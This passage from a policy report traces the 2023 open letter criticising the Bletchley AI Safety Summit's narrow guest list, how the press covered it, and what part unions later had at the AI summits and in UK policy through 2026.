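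Marietje Schaake of Stanford chaired the roundtable on society. Her summary applied the language of existential risk to harms from known systems, calling them "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". It also recommended that governments involve a wide cross-section of citizens in decisions about AI, for example through advisory boards. The group on loss of control was more cautious than the letter might suggest, agreeing that current models posed no existential risk and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that escaped human control. Scientists at the last roundtable warned about concentrated power and wanted to hear from the public.

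The participants did discuss discrimination, inequality and market power. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that they wanted governments to tackle current harms with "the same energy" as those at the frontier. It also records that they found misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability particularly pressing. The government wrote the summary itself, so it is not an independent account.

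Work hardly appears in either document. The Chair's Summary mentions skills and new jobs, but neither text mentions dismissal by software or monitoring at work. The Institute for the Future of Work, which signed the letter, complained in *AI as Co-Pilot* (2023) that work had not been on the formal agenda. Abigail Gilbert, a director there, gave Warwick Business School a more favourable account, claiming that the conversations at Bletchley had put "a far greater emphasis on work and people’s experience of it". The institute is not on the attendee list, so Gilbert was probably relying on what others had told her. People may well have talked about jobs without the note-takers recording it.

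### Who could speak on the second day?

Clifford told MPs that the smaller second day had a separate invitation list and two parallel meetings. Donelan chaired one for ministers from all 28 countries, including China, on a joint scientific report about frontier AI. Sunak chaired the other, on security and the testing of new models, for nine developers and the countries Clifford called "like-minded".

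Amba Kak, AI Now's executive director, spoke to government leaders and company executives on the second day, although Byline Times had expected civil society to have no part in it. She told them she was "one of woefully few civil society voices in the room today", and published the speech as *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (2023). Most of it was about market power. She argued that the race to build ever larger models made everyone more dependent on the few firms that control chips, cloud computing and data, and that people representing public interests should lead the discussion. She also asked what would happen to systems already on the market with known effects on work and privacy. One of the letter's signatories therefore put much of its argument directly to the people it was meant for.

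Kak went further in an interview excerpted in AI Now Institute's *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited but Meaningful Progress*, describing "a complete industry capture of this conversation". Clifford denied to MPs that this was regulatory capture and repeated his October argument that the most powerful systems needed the most scrutiny. All nine developers agreed to let governments test their next models for extreme risks before release, which counts against complete capture because it put a new burden on the largest companies. But Clifford acknowledged that they could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow", and a voluntary promise probably suited them better than a law.

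### Did the summit need to be so small?

Clifford's main argument for a narrow summit was urgency. He expected developers to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much as GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, and nobody could predict what they would be able to do. He had joined DSIT only ten weeks before the hearing. In that time the organisers persuaded 28 countries, including the United States and China, to sign a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. The governments also agreed to meet again and to produce the scientific report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

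These were considerable results for an event that could easily have failed. Matthew Gill, in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, wrote for the Institute for Government, a think tank, that the summit had achieved its aims, "albeit narrow ones". Two weeks earlier, he thought, the same set of announcements would have looked like the upper end of what was plausible. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* called Bletchley "more a conference than a summit" but thought it mattered that governments now had the outline of a framework and a group of people to work on it. (The school was one of the organisations that attended.)

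A wider agenda might have put some of this at risk. Countries disagree about employment law, policing and discrimination, and two days would not have been enough to resolve much. What the government gained by leaving unions off the guest list is less clear. The testing agreement came out of a closed meeting with its own invitations, so extra guests on the first day would not have affected it. China took part in that first day, which Clifford described as "broad and inclusive". The venue was not a strict limit either, since about 150 people took part over the two days, compared with the 100 or so Clifford had announced. A union official could have joined Schaake's roundtable without changing its subject.

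## What effect did the letter have on press coverage and later policy?

The press covered the letter widely in the week of the summit, and some headlines repeated its wording. Its effect on policy is much harder to find. Union leaders spoke at the Paris summit in 2025, and one took a leading role in a British government partnership in 2026, but there is no direct evidence that the letter caused either, and both have more likely explanations.

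### How much coverage was there?

The organisers logged the letter's media coverage from 30 October to 6 November in *AI Summit Open Letter media appearances* (2023). The log has 49 entries: 39 online items, two news agencies and eight broadcasts. The first is an exclusive in the Financial Times, which also printed a letter to the editor that referred to the open letter.

The total overstates how many journalists wrote about the letter. The entries for ABC News, the Houston Chronicle and Industrial Equipment News all link to the same AP article, and AP also has its own entry. A CNBC guide to the summit's attendees appears twice, the second time on the website of an NBC station in Connecticut. The Economic Times of India, Africanews and TRT World ran stories under the same headline, so they probably all used one agency report. Without these repeats, about 43 items remain. One is a Guardian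 column from 16 November, ten days after the log's closing date. Another is Cantwell-Corn's press release, which the website FE News reprinted under its original headline.

The organisers said only that the online items "mostly" referred to the letter or the press release. One of the links leads to a telecoms site's story about a G7 code of conduct for AI.

The log undercounts broadcast coverage. One entry covers the BBC's six and ten o'clock television news, another covers eight regional BBC radio stations, and a third covers three appearances on LBC News. Connected by Data's spokespeople made these appearances, so audiences heard the argument from its supporters. The broadcasts probably reached far more people than the letter's website, which had about 4,600 visitors.

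### What did reporters do with it?

AP gave the letter one sentence in a long article about frontier AI. The article's evidence for the signatories' case came from someone else, Deb Raji, a Berkeley researcher who has studied algorithmic bias. She pointed to police facial recognition in the UK that made many more false matches for Black people, and to an algorithm that had botched school exam results. AP also included a line on the government's position and asked DeepMind and OpenAI for comment, without success. The article covered the summit's critics in general, in a fairly balanced way, and most of it would have been the same without the letter.

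Computer Weekly, by contrast, quoted most of the letter, added comments from all three coordinators and listed many of the signatories. For the government's side, it used Sunak's speech of four days earlier. The article gave a full account of the signatories' views but did not report how often software dismisses people or whether a court had ever ruled on the practice, although the Amsterdam judgments against Uber were only months old.

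Sky News used the letter's phrase "here and now" in a headline about Elon Musk's arrival and spoke to Mary Towers of the TUC. The Guardian's three entries in the log are all opinion columns, whose writers have no duty to ask the government for a reply.

Much of this criticism was already in circulation, and journalists had several sources for it. AP quoted Francine Bennett, interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who had told a panel the week before that the summit's focus was "a bit too narrow". On the same day as the letter, a rival event in London, the People's Summit for AI Safety, attacked the government for ignoring current harms and giving large technology companies a leading role. Its press release, The Citizens' *AI Experts, Civil Society, Advocates and Tech Leaders Call Out* (2023), closely resembled the letter.

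The letter's own contribution is easiest to trace through the phrase "missed opportunity", which appeared in AP's article and in headlines at Computer Weekly, the Morning Star and National Technology. Reporters could also cite its more than 100 signatories and the backing of union federations with many millions of members. The signatories were not the first to criticize the summit as too narrow, but they made that criticism easier to report and gave workers a larger place in it.

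### Which errors spread?

Reporters' most common mistake was to call all the signatories organisations. The TUC's own release was imprecise on this point, so reporters were not solely to blame. Computer Weekly repeated the error the following May.

Verdict, a business technology site, described the signatories as "over 100 union groups and officials", which left out the human rights groups, the technologists and two of the three coordinators. It also said the letter was about workers at risk of displacement by AI, but the signatories had written about people who lose their jobs because of how software assessed them, which can happen even when the job still exists. Verdict then quoted a software executive on why AI should complement workers rather than replace them, which did not address the signatories' complaint.

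The most misleading error was in British Safety Council's *Working people should have say in AI*, which wrongly listed both the Alan Turing Institute and the AI Council as signatories. The article itself called the AI Council a "former" committee, so it could not have signed the letter.

Computer Weekly also attributed the phrase "future, apocalyptic risks" to the letter, but it came from Abby Burke's comment for Open Rights Group. The signatories wrote of "remote 'existential risks'", which is dismissive but less mocking.

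### Did the government listen more in 2024?

Officials noticed the coverage. A week after the letter, Emran Mian complained to MPs that reports of a split between civil society and industry were overdone. In January 2024 the Technology Secretary and DSIT staff held a two-stage consultation with civil society on the AI white paper. According to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, participants included Gina Neff of the TUC's AI taskforce, so the minister heard from someone close to the letter's organisers within three months.

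The government had enough reason to hold these meetings because it still had to respond to the people who had commented on its March 2023 white paper. The complaints about Bletchley may also have encouraged it to hold them.

The response came in February and proposed no new law on AI at work. Paul Nowak, the TUC's general secretary, accused ministers of "ducking" the issue. In a statement published by politics.co.uk, the TUC said unions "have been marginalised along with broader civil society", repeating the letter's complaint almost word for word. Nowak contrasted this with the United States, where he said unions were central to AI policy-making. By the TUC's account, then, the letter had not yet achieved its aims.

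The same statement promised the taskforce's draft AI and employment bill. The TUC had planned that bill before the letter, so it can't be attributed to the letter. The draft came out in April but has not become law.

### Who spoke for workers at the later summits?

South Korea and the UK co-hosted the second summit in May 2024. The participants list in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) again includes no trade union. It has nine entries under academia and civil society, compared with 46 at Bletchley. Four of the nine are universities or research institutes, and the other five include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Future of Life Institute, which had both attended Bletchley.

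A simple explanation is that the Seoul hosts reused the first summit's invitation list, as *The AI Seoul Summit*, by the American think tank CSIS, reports. If so, the exclusions from Bletchley were still in place six months later, and the letter had not changed them.

Ten governments and the EU signed a declaration in Seoul that committed them to "actively" include a wide range of stakeholders in discussions of AI. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) called this more explicit than the Bletchley Declaration and mentioned the open letter, but did not claim that the letter had led to the new wording. Governments often promise inclusion in such declarations, and fewer independent groups attended the Seoul summit than the Bletchley summit.

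The Paris summit in February 2025 was the first at which unions had a visible place. Christy Hoffman of UNI Global Union, who had called the exclusion from Bletchley shameful, joined a panel on the future of work. According to UNI Global Union's *UNI GS to AI Action Summit* (2025), the other speakers were the chief executives of Airbus and the recruitment company Adecco and the head of the International Labour Organization. Sonia Kgomo, a former Facebook content moderator, represented African data workers. Eric Manzi, deputy general secretary of the International Trade Union Confederation, also spoke, according to the confederation's statement in Scoop's *AI Action Summit*.

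The summit also produced a pledge on trustworthy AI at work. More than 70 employers signed it, committing to collective bargaining and to consulting unions, according to UNI Global Union's *Trustworthy AI pledge shows employer support for collective bargaining* (2025). The pledge does not bind them as a law would, but it was much closer to the TUC's concerns than anything in the official record of Bletchley.

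The change of host explains the two federations' place at the Paris summit better than the 2023 letter does, although both had signed it. France ran a summit about "action" rather than safety, included work as a topic, and invited over 1,000 people instead of about 100. Connected by Data was involved in the preparations. Its *Annual Report 2024–25* describes work with several partners to strengthen civil society's voice in Paris, but does not state that this work, or the letter, secured a place for any union.

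Many unions were still unhappy. On the day Hoffman spoke, the European Trade Union Confederation sent an open letter to President Macron. The letter asked governments to give unions better representation at future AI summits, Pascale Davies (2025) reported in *Major trade union group calls on Macron and AI Summit*. UNI itself described Hoffman as one of the few participants who spoke directly for workers. Other union representatives held a "counter-summit" in a theatre less than a kilometre away, where they warned that chatbots were already destroying jobs (VOA, 2025).

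The February 2026 summit in New Delhi was the first in the series that people could attend without an invitation, and the organisers recorded 600,000 participants. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) cites Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, who welcomed the open attendance but observed that civil society had no part in the main discussions on the fourth day, when the heads of the big technology companies attended. Nelson was speaking on the summit's only all-women panel, which was held in a distant room in the last session of the last day.

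In an essay published shortly before the New Delhi summit, AI Now Institute (2026) observed that the second day of these summits had consistently been given to closed talks between governments and industry, with very few civil society groups present. Amba Kak, who attended the Bletchley summit, had made the same complaint there.

Two of the letter's signatories assessed the New Delhi summit differently. Amnesty International's *Global/India* (2026) described strong engagement with civil society and affected communities as "woefully absent from the start". Mozilla's *Behind the Velvet Rope* (2026) was more positive about the subject matter, reporting that discussions covered bias, inclusion, jobs and other already observable effects. Both can be right, because a summit can discuss the harms that the signatories wanted on the agenda and still keep the people who suffer them off the main stage.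 Neither Amnesty nor Alanoca and Okolo mention a union on the programme, which suggests that Paris had not set a firm precedent.

### What changed in Britain under Labour?

Labour, which has historic ties to the unions, replaced the Conservatives in government in July 2024, but the first signs of change were weak. In February 2025 an MP asked whether ministers had consulted unions on the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for economic growth through AI, published the month before. In her answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the minister Feryal Clark referred to roundtables and "wide engagement with experts", and added that ministers had "recently met" the TUC's assistant general secretary to discuss the plan. She did not say in that answer whether the meeting took place before the government had finished writing the plan.

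In December another MP asked for a summit with technology companies and unions on the future of work. Kanishka Narayan, by then the minister for AI, did not agree to one. He replied that the government "routinely" brought unions together with industry and academics, according to the answer published by Parallel Parliament.

Six months later the government held a summit of roughly that kind, the AI Adoption Summit on 8 June 2026. It invited unions, technology companies and industry leaders, and announced more than £200 million to help businesses use AI. Two days earlier it had launched the Early Careers Jobs Alliance, a £20 million partnership to study how AI is changing entry-level work and to help employers redesign it. Mike Clancy, the general secretary of Prospect, co-chairs the alliance with Katie Gallagher, who leads the trade body Manchester Digital. The UK government's *Entry-level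 jobs support, AI bootcamps and tech training* promised a first report in the autumn.

Prospect signed the 2023 letter, and its leader, Clancy, now has a formal position from which to influence AI policy. This is the nearest thing in Britain to the "equal seat" that the signatories asked for, but they wanted a say in how governments make AI safe, and Clancy's alliance covers only young people's first jobs, beginning in the digital sector. The UK government's *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders* also reports that ministers signed a joint statement with Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The government said that workers should have a say in how employers introduce AI, but none of the measures it listed gives them a right to one.

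Kate Bell of the TUC called Labour's AI support package "tentative first steps". In Morning Star's *Labour’s AI support package lacks ‘concrete action,’ unions say*, she asked for legal rights over how employers introduce AI and for workers' representatives on company boards. The Labour government had by then passed the data law that made it easier for organisations to let software take significant decisions about people. Unions had better access to ministers than in 2023, but their members had weaker legal protection against automated dismissal.

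Factors other than the letter explain the better access. The governing party had changed, and AI had advanced, so that by 2026 it was affecting graduate recruitment and office work in ways that ministers could not leave to specialists. The government also wanted Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country, which employers will find easier if unions cooperate. The letter may have helped establish the TUC and Prospect as organisations with something to say about AI, but the unions' own research and lobbying began earlier and continued for longer.

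### What does Connected by Data say now?

In its annual report for 2023–24, Connected by Data claimed that the letter had helped "drive civil society and worker voice in AI to the top of the agenda". The claim is fair for a few days of news coverage, but not for the summit's agenda, which the government had settled before the letter appeared, or for the policy that followed in February.

Connected by Data continued to use open letters after the change of government. In June 2025, after the Prime Minister launched a national drive for AI skills, the organisation's Tim Davies drafted another, *Critical AI literacy for all* (2025). It asked the government to also fund independent teaching that would help people think critically about AI.

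Jeni Tennison returned to the 2023 letter after the New Delhi summit, in Deccan Herald's *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public*. Tennison recalled the letter's warnings but did not credit it with changing policy. Tennison now thinks that Bletchley, though "undoubtedly an exclusive affair", came closer than any later summit to winning concrete commitments from governments and bringing AI's advocates face to face with their critics, and that the few civil society groups in the room visibly influenced the chair's summary. In Tennison's view, Paris was more open to outside ideas, but national competition and the search for investment took over, and New Delhi offered inclusion mainly as a slogan.

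Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. Tennison hopes that Switzerland, with its tradition of direct democracy, will give the public a larger role, but warns that the work has to start now because last-minute planning at the previous summits left too little room for real negotiation.
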